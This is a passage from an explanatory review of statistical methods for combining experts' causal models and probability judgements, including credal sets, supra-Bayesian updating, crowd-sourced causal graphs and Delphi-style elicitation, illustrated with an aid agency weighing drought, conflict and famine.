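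It can also be too easy for one model to explain another. If a model makes C equal to some background variable, it can explain almost any observation of C by supposing that the background variable happened to have the right value each time. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore count how many different background conditions an explanation needs and suggest giving less weight to combinations that need many. The choice of penalty matters. In one of their examples, a combined model that needs four conditions has a weight of 0.47 without any penalty and 0.28 if the agency divides by the number of conditions. With an exponential penalty it has 0.09. (The paper gives 0.03, because it leaves out the penalty for uncombined models.)

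### Different levels of detail

Both methods assume that a shared variable means the same thing in each model, so neither deals with an expert who has merged one variable into another. Schooltink and Zennaro study models that describe the same system at different levels of detail. One of their models covers deer, squirrels, berry bushes and hunting by humans, and another covers wolves, eagles, red deer, fallow deer and squirrels. They map both to a coarser model with humans, predators, deer and squirrels, in which the number of deer is the sum of red and fallow deer.

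This works well only if intervening in the detailed model and then adding up the results gives the same answer as adding up first and then intervening in the coarse model. That condition would fail if red deer competed with squirrels for food and fallow deer did not, because the effect of adding 100 deer would then depend on their species, and no single figure in the coarse model could be right. Even when the coarse model is consistent with both detailed ones, other coarse models may be too.

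A common level of detail also lets researchers merge data. In a simulation with 2,000 observations from one model and 4,000 from the other, Schooltink and Zennaro estimated the joint distribution of deer and squirrels. The error was 0.34 with one dataset alone, 0.77 with the other alone, and 0.22 with the two merged.

### Learning from overlapping datasets

When researchers have data instead of experts' models, they can sometimes learn how two variables are related even if nobody has measured them together. Suzuki, Kanamori and colleagues (2026), in *I-CAM-UV*, describe three earlier methods that do this: ION, by Tillman, Danks and Glymour; IOD, by Tillman and Spirtes; and COmbINE, by Triantafillou and Tsamardinos. Each looks for all the partial ancestral graphs over the combined variables that are consistent with the independencies found in the separate datasets. These graphs leave open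 any arrow directions that the data can't determine.

Suzuki and colleagues' method lists fully directed graphs. In one of their examples, with variable names added here, the first dataset covers drought, river levels and famine, and the second covers river levels, harvests and famine. In the first, drought affects river levels, and only a missing variable can explain how drought and famine are related. In the second, harvests affect famine.

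Harvests are the only variable missing from the first dataset, so they must connect drought to famine. Either drought affects harvests or harvests affect drought, even though no dataset contains both. Drought can't also affect famine directly. If it did, river levels and famine would have a common cause missing from the second dataset, and the method would have found signs of it there. That leaves two graphs, and we can choose between them because we know that harvests don't cause droughts.

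This reasoning holds only if the datasets follow the same causal graph, the combined variables include every common cause, and the analysis of each dataset is free of errors. When no graph fits perfectly, the method lists the graphs with the fewest inconsistencies, which may not include the true one.

### The causal marginal problem

The statistical marginal problem is to determine whether any joint distribution fits a set of distributions over overlapping variables, and whether there is only one. No joint distribution fits the three experts whose pairs always differ. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022) study the same problem for causal models in *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem*.

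Their main example can be restated in terms of famine. Suppose drought and conflict are independent. One study finds that famine occurs in half of all years and is equally common in years with and without conflict. Another finds that famine never occurs without drought. Nobody has recorded all three variables together.

The first study fits both a model in which conflict never makes any difference and one in which it always does, causing famine in half of all years and preventing it in the other half. No experiment limited to conflict and famine could tell these models apart, because they differ only in what *would* have happened in a particular year. But the second study rules out the model in which conflict always matters, because in years without drought there is no famine whether or not there is conflict.

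If drought occurs in 60% of years, it must bring famine in five out of six of those years for famine to occur in half of all years. Conflict could then make the difference in at most a third of drought years, or 20% of all years. If drought occurs in only half of all years, it always brings famine, so conflict never makes a difference.

Gresele and colleagues found in simulations that a second study narrowed the possible models in at least 30% of cases. The second study can rule out models in which a cause has a lot of influence, but never those in which the cause has as little influence as the study of that cause allows.

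Whether separate studies are enough depends on the graph. Gresele and colleagues point out that if there are no hidden common causes, and each variable appears with all its direct causes in at least one study, the studies contain as much information as a single study of all the variables. Studies of two variables at a time can meet this condition for a chain or a common cause, but not for a common effect. Suppose drought and conflict are independent and each has a probability of 0.5. A climatologist says that famine has a probability of 0.4 with drought and 0.2 without it, and a political scientist gives the same figures for conflict. The probability of famine when both occur could be anything from 0.4 to 0.8.

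### What experts' models lack

These methods are difficult to apply to experts' models. The marginal problem has no solution unless the distributions match on the variables they share, and two experts who both include drought will usually give it different probabilities. *Beyond Internal Data* averages the figures for the shared variable when its two datasets differ. The agency could do the same, but the result would no longer match what each expert said.

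Methods for overlapping datasets also require information about which variables are independent and which are related for reasons that don't appear in the dataset. A researcher can test for both in data, but an expert's graph may lack an arrow only because she didn't think of it, and it rarely marks dependencies she can't explain. Gresele and colleagues assume the causal graph is known, but experts often disagree about it.

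The methods for merging structural causal models need complete equations but no data. In Sampson, Winship and Knight's graphs, most arrows have only a plus or minus sign, and some have neither, so Alrajeh and colleagues could not check their third condition and had to assume it held.

The agency can fill some of these gaps by showing each expert the variables the others used and asking whether she ruled them out, held them fixed, included them under another name or never considered them. For a common effect such as famine, it also needs at least one person willing to judge all the causes together.

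## Keeping rival models apart as a set of probabilities

A group can also keep its experts' joint distributions separate in a credal set instead of merging them. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that together represent a belief. The group can then report a range for each event, from the lowest probability that any distribution in the set assigns it (its lower probability) to the highest (its upper probability).

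Suppose one of the aid agency's experts puts the probabilities of drought and instability at 0.5 each, and the other puts them at 0.8 and 0.6. The agency then reports a range of 0.5 to 0.8 for drought and 0.5 to 0.6 for instability. News of a drought doesn't change the range for instability, because it doesn't change either expert's probability of instability.

### Two principles for settling a disagreement

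Elkin and Wheeler, in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, argue for such sets from two principles:

- **Reasonable range**: the peers' new probability for an event should lie between the lowest and the highest that any of them gave it.
- **Preservation of irrelevant evidence**: if every peer thinks that B is irrelevant to A, and nobody changes her mind about this after learning of the disagreement, the resolution should keep B irrelevant to A.

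In Elkin and Wheeler's example, two meteorologists assign probabilities of 0.40 and 0.55 to rain, and 0.2 and 0.6 to a biased coin landing heads. Both regard the coin and the weather as unrelated. In the equal-weight average, learning that the coin landed heads raises the probability of rain from 0.475 to about 0.51. If the meteorologists adopt this average but still treat the coin as irrelevant, a bettor can exploit the inconsistency. If they accept the dependence, they should be willing to pay something to see the coin before forecasting the weather, which Elkin and Wheeler call absurd. Giving one meteorologist all the weight avoids both problems but is hardly a compromise.

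Other standard compromises violate one principle or the other. The geometric pool keeps the coin and the weather independent, but it can leave the reasonable range, as when it gave 0.56 to a dry day that both forecasters put at 0.5. Averaging the probabilities of heads and rain separately and then multiplying can also leave that range. It gives a probability of 0.505 that heads and rain both happen or both fail to happen, which is lower than the meteorologists' 0.56 and 0.51.

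But a single distribution can satisfy both principles here. If heads has a probability of 0.30, rain has a probability of 0.42 and the two are independent, the probability of every event built from them stays within the meteorologists' range. No standard rule selects these figures, and in other cases no such compromise exists, as with the two experts on the bent coin who gave heads probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 on each toss.

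The second principle also doesn't specify which judgements of irrelevance peers should keep once they discover that they disagree. Elkin and Wheeler describe two urns that both peers know have the same contents: 99 balls of one colour and one of the other. One peer is sure that most are red, the other that most are white. Each initially thinks that a draw from the first urn is irrelevant to a draw from the second. Once they discover their disagreement, they realise that the first draw will almost certainly show who is right, so they should no longer think it irrelevant. Dropping this judgement doesn't violate the principle, which covers only judgements that the peers keep.

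Elkin and Wheeler also argue that a peer should adopt the whole range instead of keeping her own figure. The second meteorologist would pay up to 55 cents for a ticket that pays one euro if it rains. Her equally competent colleague would pay no more than 40, which suggests she may be overpaying. By the same reasoning, he may be selling too cheaply at any price below 55. If both adopt the range, they buy only at 40 cents or less and sell only at 55 or more.

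Reporting only a few ranges can hide what the experts believe about independence. Suppose two other meteorologists give heads and rain the same probabilities as the first two, but one thinks heads raises the probability of rain from 0.40 to 0.55, and the other thinks heads lowers it from 0.55 to 0.40. As with the first pair, the range for rain is 0.40 to 0.55 both before and after they learn that the coin landed heads, but neither of them thinks the coin and the rain are independent. The difference shows only if someone also asks for the range given tails, which is about 0.36 to 0.78. A group that cares about independence should therefore keep the full distributions, not only the ranges.

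### The problem with filling in the averages

Many theories of credal sets require the set to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Stewart and Ojea Quintana present the philosopher Isaac Levi's argument for convexity, which is that someone who suspends judgement between two views should also keep an open mind about the possible compromises between them, and weighted averages are such compromises.

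But these averages are linear pools, so they bring back the dependence that the set was meant to avoid.

Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, a paper that first appeared in 1992, show how this can cost money. An agent knows that a coin's probability of heads is between 0.1 and 0.5, and that its tosses are independent. A convex set lets her use the equal average of the distributions at the two ends, which gives two heads a probability of 0.13 and heads followed by tails 0.17. At these odds, she should be willing to make two bets with an opponent:

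- She pays $13 for a ticket that returns $100 if both tosses land heads.
- She sells for $25.50 a ticket that pays $150 if the coin lands heads and then tails.

If the true probability of heads is *p*, the opponent's expected profit is

−250p² + 150p − 12.5

This is positive for every *p* between 0.1 and 0.5, peaks at $10 when *p* is 0.3, and is zero at both ends. An agent who thinks that one of two experts must be right, and so that the coin's probability of heads is either exactly 0.1 or exactly 0.5, loses nothing by these bets. So the example is a good argument against using that average when intermediate values are possible, but a weak one against averaging two rival experts.

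A group can avoid the problem by dropping convexity and keeping only the experts' own distributions, or it can keep the averages and accept a weaker kind of independence. Stewart and Ojea Quintana prove that if all the experts regard two events as independent, the convex set gives the second event the same range of probabilities before and after the group learns of the first. News of a drought shifts weight within each average towards the expert who expected it, but the set already contains every possible weighting. In the aid agency's case, the range for instability therefore stays at 0.5 to 0.6.

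### What independence means for a set

For a single distribution, the usual definitions of independence are equivalent, apart from complications with events of probability zero. For a set they are not. Couso, Moral and Walley (1999), in *Examples of Independence for Imprecise Probabilities*, compare several of them using two urns with ten balls each. The first urn has five red balls, two white ones and three of unknown colour, so the probability of drawing red is between 0.5 and 0.8. The second has three red, three white and four unknown, so the probability is between 0.3 and 0.7. Someone draws one ball from each. The table shows how probable it is that the two balls match in colour:

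| What we assume about the two draws | Range for a match |
|---|---|
| Independent in every member of the set | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| Strong independence: independent at the set's extreme points | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| Epistemic independence: neither colour changes the range for the other | 0.32 to 0.68 |
| Epistemic irrelevance: the first colour doesn't change the range for the second | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Nothing about how the draws are related | 0 to 1 |

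The extreme points of a convex set are the members that are not averages of other members. Strong independence requires the events to be independent at the extreme points but allows them to be dependent in the averages. The first two ranges are the same because averaging can't produce a probability outside the range of values at the extreme points.

Epistemic irrelevance can hold in only one direction. Suppose there are two urns of the second kind, whose unknown balls may differ, and the colour of the first ball determines which urn the second ball comes from. The probability that the second ball is red ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 whatever the colour of the first. But if the second ball is red, the range for the probability that the first was red widens from 0.5–0.8 to 0.3–0.9. Epistemic independence rules this out by requiring irrelevance in both directions.

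Epistemic independence can still be lost when the agency learns something new. Cozman's *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* gives an example, restated here with drought and conflict. Each has a probability between 0.4 and 0.5, and the agency starts with the largest set of distributions that makes them epistemically independent. Suppose it then learns that the probability of conflict is exactly 4/9 and discards every distribution that gives another value. One of the remaining distributions gives conflict a probability of only 0.4 when there is no drought, so drought has become relevant to conflict, although the agency learned nothing about how they are related. Cozman generalises a theorem by Serafín Moral and Andrés Cano showing that strong independence is essentially the condition under which epistemic independence survives all such refinements.

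Couso, Moral and Walley disagree about which notion suits cases without a known random mechanism. Walley prefers the epistemic notions because they have a simple meaning in terms of the bets someone would accept. Couso and Moral think strong independence is appropriate whenever the two processes are causally unrelated. The aid agency's experts believe drought and instability are causally unrelated, so strong independence seems to fit their case better.

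The agency also has to decide whether to combine one expert's probability for one event with the other expert's probability for another. If one expert gives drought and instability a probability of 0.1 each and the other gives them 0.9 each, both experts put the probability that both events happen or neither does at 0.82. That is the only value if the set contains just these two distributions. But if the first expert could be right about drought and the second about instability, the agency should add the two mixed cases, and the range becomes 0.18 to 0.82. Couso and colleagues use "strong independence" only for sets that include all such combinations, while Cozman also uses it for sets that don't.

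### Credal networks

A credal network is a causal graph with probability tables, like a Bayesian network, but each row of a table can contain a range or list of probabilities instead of a single figure. For example, the probability of conflict after a poor harvest might be 0.2 to 0.4. Under strong independence, choosing one value from every row gives an ordinary Bayesian network, and multiplying the values gives its joint distribution. The credal network represents all the distributions produced this way, usually together with their averages.

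This is like pooling the experts' probability tables, but without averaging them. The earlier graph of rainfall, yields, conflict and famine needs nine probabilities, so if two experts disagree about all of them, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible networks. If three experts all disagree, there are 3⁹ = 19,683.

Choosing the rows separately can produce ranges that no expert would accept. In the fertiliser example, two experts disagreed about soil damage and its effects, but both put the probability of a good harvest on fertilised land at 0.5. If a credal network lists both experts' figures in every row, that probability ranges from 0.30 to 0.82. The 0.30 figure combines the first expert's high risk of soil damage with the second's small direct benefit from fertiliser. The range violates Elkin and Wheeler's first principle, under which the only reasonable probability is 0.5. The agency can avoid this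 by keeping each expert's network whole, which makes sense unless it thinks an expert who is right about one row may well be wrong about another.

Epistemic independence is harder to use in a graph. In an ordinary chain, such as drought → poor harvest → famine → migration, learning about the drought and the harvest doesn't help predict migration once we know whether there was a famine. Cozman points out that this independence can fail in a chain built on epistemic independence, so the ordinary rules for reading independencies off a graph no longer apply.

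### What a group gains by not averaging

Stewart and Ojea Quintana prove that the convex set satisfies event-wise independence, unanimity, marginalisation and external Bayesianity. Among rules that produce a single distribution, only dictatorial ones satisfy all four. The set of the experts' own distributions, without the averages, satisfies all four and also preserves every shared independence. In *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, they show that convex pooling also commutes with several other kinds of updating.

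These results are less impressive than they sound, because the set without averages satisfies the conditions by leaving the experts' opinions unchanged. Updating each distribution in the set gives the same result as updating each expert's distribution before forming the set. Stewart and Ojea Quintana concede that, in a sense, this method does not aggregate the opinions at all. They defend it as a way to find common ground before an inquiry starts, when a group shouldn't assume an answer to the questions that divide it. Ojea Quintana, in *Radical Pooling and Imprecise Probabilities*, extends the idea to experts who disagree even about which possibilities to consider.

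The obvious drawback is that the ranges can be too wide to be useful. Stewart and Ojea Quintana discuss Robert Nau's objection that pooling more opinions in this way can only widen the range, whereas consulting more experts should be able to make a group more certain. They reply that people who disagree more have less common ground, and that a group should reduce its uncertainty through research instead of pooling. This is a reasonable answer for researchers planning a joint study, but it doesn't help an agency that consulted a tenth expert to learn more and has to decide this month.

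Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) find that of the five methods they compare, only the set without averages has every property on their list, including independence preservation. But they point out that one expert with extreme views can stretch the range to 0.01–0.99, because the method has no weights, and that it isn't clear how best to add them. Sets are also hard to check against events, because no measure of their accuracy yet works the way standard scores do for single probabilities, and several impossibility theorems are obstacles to finding one.

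### When learning widens the range

Finding out whether something is true can also widen a range of probabilities whatever the answer, which is known as dilation. Suppose two experts each give drought a probability of 0.5 and conflict a probability of 0.5. One thinks drought causes conflict, and gives conflict a probability of 0.8 in a drought and 0.2 otherwise. The other thinks drought keeps armies at home, and reverses these figures. The agency starts with a probability of conflict of exactly 0.5, but the range becomes 0.2 to 0.8 whether it learns that there is a drought or that there isn't.

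This can make information look harmful. Suppose the agency can pay $400 for insurance that pays $1,000 if conflict breaks out. Before the agency hears about the weather, both experts value the insurance at $100 more than it costs. After either piece of news, one of them values it at $200 less than it costs, so an agency that judges options by their worst expected value would refuse it. By that standard, the agency would do better to buy the insurance before it gets the news.

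The wider range describes the experts' opinions correctly, since they disagree about what a drought means. Stewart and Ojea Quintana note that dilation can occur in the short run, even though enough evidence generally narrows the range. Dilation can't occur between two events that every expert regards as independent, because learning about one leaves each expert's probability for the other unchanged. In the urn example, if we assume nothing about how the draws are related, seeing the first ball widens the range for a red second ball from 0.3–0.7 to 0–1.

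### One decision under different rules

A range doesn't tell an agency what to do, so it also needs a decision rule. Three common ones are:

- **Γ-maximin**: choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest.
- **E-admissibility**: allow any option that has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set.
- **Maximality**: allow any option unless some other option is better under every distribution in the set.

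Kyburg and Pittarelli's paper contains an example, which Cozman also discusses, where these rules disagree. To apply it to the aid agency, suppose next year's main problem will be drought, conflict or neither. Expert 1 gives these probabilities of 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8, while Expert 2 gives them 3/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The agency can fund one of three programmes:

| | Value if drought | Value if conflict | Value if neither | Expected value, Expert 1 | Expected value, Expert 2 |
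|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain store | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.13 | 3.13 |
| Cash payments | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 3.56 | 2.94 |
| Mediation | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4.38 | 1.88 |

Γ-maximin selects the grain store because its lowest expected value is 3.13, compared with 2.94 for cash payments and 1.88 for mediation. E-admissibility allows mediation, which is best according to Expert 1, and the grain store, which is best according to Expert 2. Maximality allows all three.

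Adding the averages to the set changes the result under E-admissibility. In the equal average, cash payments have an expected value of 3.25 and the other two programmes 3.13 each, so all three become admissible. Kyburg and Pittarelli consider this unnecessary indecision. But cash payments are both experts' second choice, and an agency that wants a compromise might well prefer them to a programme that one expert ranks last. Keeping the experts' views strictly apart excludes cash payments, the most natural compromise in this case.

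The averages don't affect Γ-maximin, maximality, or any choice between just two options. This is why many writers thought that nothing in a person's behaviour could justify a non-convex set. Cozman describes how Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues answered this by deriving such sets from axioms about choices among several options.

Keeping the experts' own distributions also lets a group respect its members' unanimous preferences and their shared independence judgements without a dictator, provided that the members value outcomes alike and the group uses maximality or Γ-maximin. But maximality may permit several options without guiding the agency's choice among them. Γ-maximin usually settles the choice, but it judges each option only by the expert who thinks worst of it, so a single extreme pessimist can determine what the agency does.

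## Treating experts' models as evidence

The aid agency could also treat what its experts say as data, as a doctor treats a test result, and ask how likely they would be to say it if the world were a given way. Peter Morris, Simon French and Dennis Lindley developed this supra-Bayesian approach in the 1970s and 1980s. The agency needs its own prior probability for each state ω. It also needs a likelihood, which is the probability that the experts would report the distributions Pr₁, …, Prₙ if ω were the true state. Bayes' rule then gives

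Pr(ω | Pr₁, …, Prₙ) = c × Pr(Pr₁, …, Prₙ | ω) × Pr(ω)

where c makes the results sum to one.

Treating a single expert's judgment as evidence can be very simple. Morris (1977), in *Combining Expert Judgments*, proved that someone who hears a calibrated expert's probabilities for a numerical quantity should multiply them by her own and rescale the result. With several experts, the right update depends on how their evidence is related.

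### Two experts who say the same thing

Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, shows this with marbles. Carmen has an urn with 25 white and 25 black marbles. She secretly marks one at random and puts it in a jar with nine others from the urn. An expert sees seven white marbles in the jar and gives a probability of 0.7 that the marked one is white. Carmen then replaces the nine unmarked marbles with a new random nine and shows the jar to a second expert, who also happens to see seven white marbles and says 0.7.

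Someone who hears both reports should give a probability of 0.84. Each report favours white by 7 to 3, so together they favour it by 49 to 9. In general, if the experts report y and z, the answer is

yz / (yz + (1 − y)(1 − z))

If the second expert had looked at the same ten marbles as the first, her report would add nothing and the answer would be 0.7. When the experts share half their evidence, Weatherson's approximation gives 0.77, about halfway between that answer and the one for experts who share no evidence.

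The combined probability also depends on the starting probability. Suppose the agency and both experts initially gave drought a probability of 0.2, and each expert then found separate evidence that raised hers to 0.7. The agency should then raise its own to 0.96. If everyone had started at 0.9, the same two reports of 0.7 should lower the agency's probability to 0.38, because both experts would have found evidence against a drought.

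No function of the two reports alone can give all these answers. Weatherson concludes that someone who learns from experts does not always have to satisfy unanimity, since the learner in the marble case can work out exactly what each expert saw. He also cites proofs by Gallow and Bradley that averaging is incompatible with the supra-Bayesian approach.

### What happens to a shared independence

The agency doesn't need a special rule about independence, because the likelihood determines whether independence is preserved. Suppose the agency initially gives drought and instability a probability of 0.5 each and regards them as independent. An expert says that both will happen. The agency thinks she is equally likely to know or to be guessing at random.

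If her knowledge of the climate has nothing to do with her knowledge of politics, each event now has a probability of 0.75 and they remain independent. But if she either knows about both or is guessing about both, each event still has a probability of 0.75, but the probability that both happen is 0.625 instead of 0.5625. News of a drought would then raise the probability of instability to 0.83, because a drought makes it more likely that she knows about both.

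More generally, if the agency starts by treating drought and instability as independent, they stay independent when the likelihood is the product of a factor for drought and a factor for instability.

### Opposite arrows

The same method works for causal graphs. If expert *i* submits the graph Eᵢ, the probability that G is the true graph becomes

Pr(G | E₁, …, Eₙ) = c × Pr(E₁, …, Eₙ | G) × Pr(G)

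To predict an action's effect, the agency calculates it under each graph and averages the results, weighted by these probabilities.

This can reveal disagreements that pooling probabilities can't. Suppose two experts agree that a district's markets are open half the time, that it is peaceful half the time, and that it is peaceful with probability 0.8 when the markets are open. Their joint distributions are identical, so any pooling rule that satisfies unanimity returns that distribution. But Expert 1 thinks open markets keep the peace, and Expert 2 thinks peace allows markets to open. If the agency finds the two graphs equally credible, its probabilities are as follows:

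| Probability of peace if the agency… | Expert 1: markets → peace | Expert 2: peace → markets | Equal credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| sees that the markets are open | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| opens the markets itself | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| closes the markets itself | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

For the sake of peace alone, Expert 1 would pay a lot to keep the markets open and Expert 2 would pay nothing. The agency should value keeping them open half as much as Expert 1 does.

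A trial would help the agency choose between the graphs, but more observations of markets and peace wouldn't, because both graphs predict them equally well. If the agency opens the markets in one district and peace follows, its credence in Expert 1's graph rises from 0.5 to 0.62. If peace doesn't follow, its credence falls to 0.29.

The agency can also consider graphs that nobody drew. Perhaps a strong local government both opens the markets and keeps the peace, in which case opening them from outside would not make peace more likely. If the agency gives this graph the same credence as each of the other two, the probability of peace after opening the markets falls from 0.65 to 0.60.

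### Why supporters accept the lost independence

Averaging over graphs is a linear pool of the models, weighted by the agency's credences, so it too loses independencies that all the models share. Suppose drought and instability are independent in each of two models, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3 in the first and 0.6 and 0.5 in the second. If the agency has equal credence in the two models, each event has a probability of 0.4, but learning of a drought raises the probability of instability to 0.45.

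As with the bent coin, this happens only because the news shifts the agency's credence towards the second model. The events are still independent given either model, so someone who thinks people should learn by Bayes' rule has no reason to object.

The dependence also does not mislead the agency about what its actions would achieve, provided it works out the answer under each model separately before averaging. Observing that the region is stable lowers its probability of drought from 0.40 to 0.37, but bringing about stability itself leaves the probability at 0.40, because politics has no effect on the weather in either model and the agency's own action is no evidence about which model is right. If one thing has no effect on another in any of the models, it has no effect in the average either. This seems to be the best reason to average over causal models instead of pooling their joint distributions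 and then drawing a graph to fit the result.

### Experts who share their mistakes

The likelihood is the hard part to specify because, as Pennock and Wellman point out, the decision maker needs a joint distribution over everything the experts might say. Even if five experts each respond to the same yes-or-no question with one of the eleven probabilities 0, 0.1, …, 1, there are 161,051 possible sets of responses. The decision maker needs two probabilities for each set, one if the true answer is yes and another if it is no.

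Treating experts' models as evidence is manageable if we assume that the experts are independent given the truth, but that assumption can lead to serious overconfidence. Five experts who start at 0.5 and each arrive at 0.7 on separate evidence justify a probability of 0.99, but only 0.7 if they all relied on the same report. Weatherson notes that experts usually share training, and that a non-expert can't simply adjust for this because she lacks that training.

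In *Decoupled Copula Models*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Save (2025) tried to learn how strongly experts' errors are related from 47 studies with 446 experts. The experts had answered 548 test questions about numerical quantities, giving for each a median and a range meant to contain the true value with 90% probability. Save's method learns each expert's biases and the links between experts' errors from all but one of the questions in a study, and predicts the answer to the remaining one. It describes the links with a copula, a function that captures how quantities vary together separately from how each one varies by itself.

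Modelling the links made little difference. The version that Save used in the full comparison fitted the experts' errors better than assuming independence did on 39% of the held-out questions, worse on 24%, and equally well on the rest. In the final forecasts, it performed about as well as the version that assumed independence. Two kinds of copula that were more flexible did worse than independence more often than they did better, which Save takes as a sign of overfitting. Most of the improvement over existing methods seems to come from correcting individual experts' biases.

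Save offers two explanations: either dependence between experts matters little for the forecasts, or it matters but is too hard to estimate from such data. The design can't distinguish between them. A typical study had nine or ten experts and about twelve test questions. The method drops about two experts per study because it can't handle their errors, but it must still estimate dependence for more than 20 pairs of experts from about eleven questions. To avoid overfitting, the version in the final comparison treats experts as independent unless rank correlations of at least 0.7 connect them, so it ignores moderate dependence. The results are a good reason not to estimate dependence from a dozen questions, but they give only weak support for assuming it's absent. They also concern numerical estimates, and experts who trained together might make quite different errors about a quantity yet omit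 the same arrow from their causal models.

### Learning a graph from several experts

Richardson and Domingos (2003), in *Learning with Knowledge from Multiple Experts*, apply the approach to graphs, using about the simplest likelihood possible. They assume that each expert may err on each pair of variables and that, given the true graph, these errors are independent across experts and across pairs. Richardson (2004), in *Learning and Inference in Collective Knowledge Bases*, gives the details. In the standard simulation, an expert omits 40% of true arrows, reverses 10% of them, and draws a false arrow between 5% of unconnected pairs. The method assigns each possible arrow a prior probability of 0.05.

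These figures give quite different results from voting. Suppose two of five experts draw an arrow from conflict to famine and the other three draw no arrow between the two variables. A majority vote rejects the arrow, but under this likelihood, ignoring cycles, the arrow has a probability of 0.61, because experts miss true arrows far more often than they invent false ones. If there are only two experts and they draw opposite arrows, each direction has a probability of 0.45, and neither arrow exists with probability 0.10.

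The method doesn't solve every problem with voting. When three experts thought that drought causes migration but each named a different route, every arrow got one vote out of three. The method gives each of those arrows a probability of only 0.16, so it rejects them all too. It considers each pair of variables separately, so it doesn't account for the experts' agreement about the overall effect.

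Richardson says that averaging over all graphs would be ideal but takes too much computation. The method therefore picks one highly probable graph, removing the least probable arrows to break any cycles. It then uses data to fill in the tables and, optionally, to revise the graph. Picking one graph loses much of the approach's appeal. In the example of markets and peace, an agency that did so would act on a probability of 0.8 or 0.5 when its evidence supports 0.65. The example has only four variables, so the agency could average over all 543 acyclic graphs instead.

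Richardson ran tests with simulated experts on four standard networks and measured how far the learned distribution was from the true one. Starting from one expert's graph instead of a graph with no arrows closed about half of the gap to what the true graph would achieve, and starting from ten experts' graphs closed 93% to 98% of it. But the simulated experts made independent errors by design, so these results show what ten experts could achieve if real experts' errors were also independent.

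The test with real people is more informative. Nine computer users listed the direct causes of each of the 76 variables in a Microsoft network for diagnosing printer problems, then studied the correct network and answered again. When the method used data only to fill in the tables, the combined graph did better than learning from data alone and all but the best of the individual experts. When the method could also use the data to revise the graph, the starting graph made little difference to accuracy.

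Richardson also reports that, without such revision, the combined graph beat a geometric pool of the individual experts' models. This comparison overstates the pool's error, because Richardson takes it to be the average of the experts' errors. The pool's error is lower than that average by log c, where c is the constant that rescales the pool, and log c is positive whenever the experts' distributions differ. (The same term gave the pool its guaranteed profit under the logarithmic score.) It is unclear whether the combined graph would still win after this correction.

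Experts also differ in reliability. Richardson found that estimating separate error rates for each expert worked slightly better than using the same rates for all of them. *Exploiting Experts' Knowledge for Structure Learning of Bayesian Networks* (Amirkhani, Rahmati and colleagues, 2016) presents a later method that accounts for each expert's accuracy. Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern's weights for sets of compatible experts also depend on reliability, but the agency has to supply the reliability figures.

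### Causal knowledge from crowds

In *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) propose collecting causal judgements from many people, most of whom know only part of the system. They cite a 2018 study by Berenberg and Bagrow in which about 100 participants helped build a causal network with 394 variables.

In a small study, 20 people judged pairs of variables from Asia, a textbook network about the causes of breathlessness. Some participants were confident about nearly everything, while others' confidence varied a lot from question to question. Participants also disagreed far more on some questions than on others. In a separate simulation with five experts of mixed quality, averaging their answers recovered much of the causal order of a network with 37 variables, but a network with 100 variables needed more answers.

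Lin and colleagues expect individual errors to cancel out in a large crowd, but shared errors don't. They suggest checking people's answers for inconsistencies, which would catch careless participants but not a widespread, consistent misconception. They also suggest using language models as a check and as extra participants, whose answers should complement human ones without dominating them. But language models learn largely from what people have written, so they may well reproduce the same misconceptions. Asking one model to play 50 experts could also provide little more independent evidence than asking one expert 50 times.

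### Whole models or single answers

Lin and colleagues distinguish two ways to use a crowd's answers. One can infer a whole model for each person and then combine the models, or treat each answer as separate evidence about a single true graph.

Combining whole models takes less computation, and the agency can improve either step without changing the other. But it commits each expert to a graph too early. Lin and colleagues imagine a lung specialist who knows exactly how smoking causes disease but has no idea whether foreign travel matters. Once her answers become a graph, her ignorance about travel looks the same as a denial that it has any effect. Richardson and Domingos's method works through the pairs one at a time, but it has the same problem because it counts every blank as a report of no arrow.

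If the agency works with single answers, it can leave out her answer about travel and still rely on her answer about smoking. It can also estimate how hard each question is and how good each person is at answering it, though it then has many more quantities to estimate.

Single questions also let the agency ask about overall effects. Besides asking whether one variable directly affects another, Lin and colleagues ask whether it lies anywhere upstream, on a scale from −10 to 10. The three experts who disagreed about how drought causes migration could all give a high score to "drought is upstream of migration". The agency would then know that they agree on the overall effect, but not which route to put in its graph.

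The number of questions grows quickly with the number of variables. The Asia network has 8 variables and 28 pairs, but a network of 100 variables has 4,950 pairs. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend choosing each question for how much it is likely to reveal. One person's answers are also related. Someone who wrongly believes that conflict never affects harvests may also give wrong answers about food prices, migration and famine. An agency that counts these as three independent mistakes will misjudge both the person and the graph.

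## Building one Bayesian network from several experts

The methods described so far mostly start from models that experts have finished separately. In practice, groups that need a working Bayesian network usually build it together, with a modeller who knows the software and a facilitator who runs the discussion (often the same person). Many groups borrow from the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and answer again, and a facilitator combines the final answers.

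Nicholson, Mascaro and colleagues (2016), in *Delphi Elicitation for Strategic Risk Assessment*, worked with eight health experts on a network for deciding which migrants to Australia to test for tuberculosis. Mascaro, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling COVID-19 disease processes by remote elicitation of causal Bayesian networks*, had 35 experts map how the disease damages the body. Nicholson, Korb and colleagues (2020), in *BARD*, describe software that lets people with a few hours' training, whom they call analysts, build a network as a group. The three teams overlap, so their projects show how one school of modellers works, not the whole field. They settle disagreements as follows:

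| | Tuberculosis | COVID-19 | BARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | Modellers choose, with one expert's help | Experts revise the modellers' starting list | Facilitator combines the analysts' lists |
| Arrows | Experts vote | Experts talk until most of them agree | Facilitator combines the analysts' graphs or adopts one |
| Probabilities | Averages for some rows, software for the rest | Modellers enter rough figures | Facilitator combines the analysts' figures or adopts one set |
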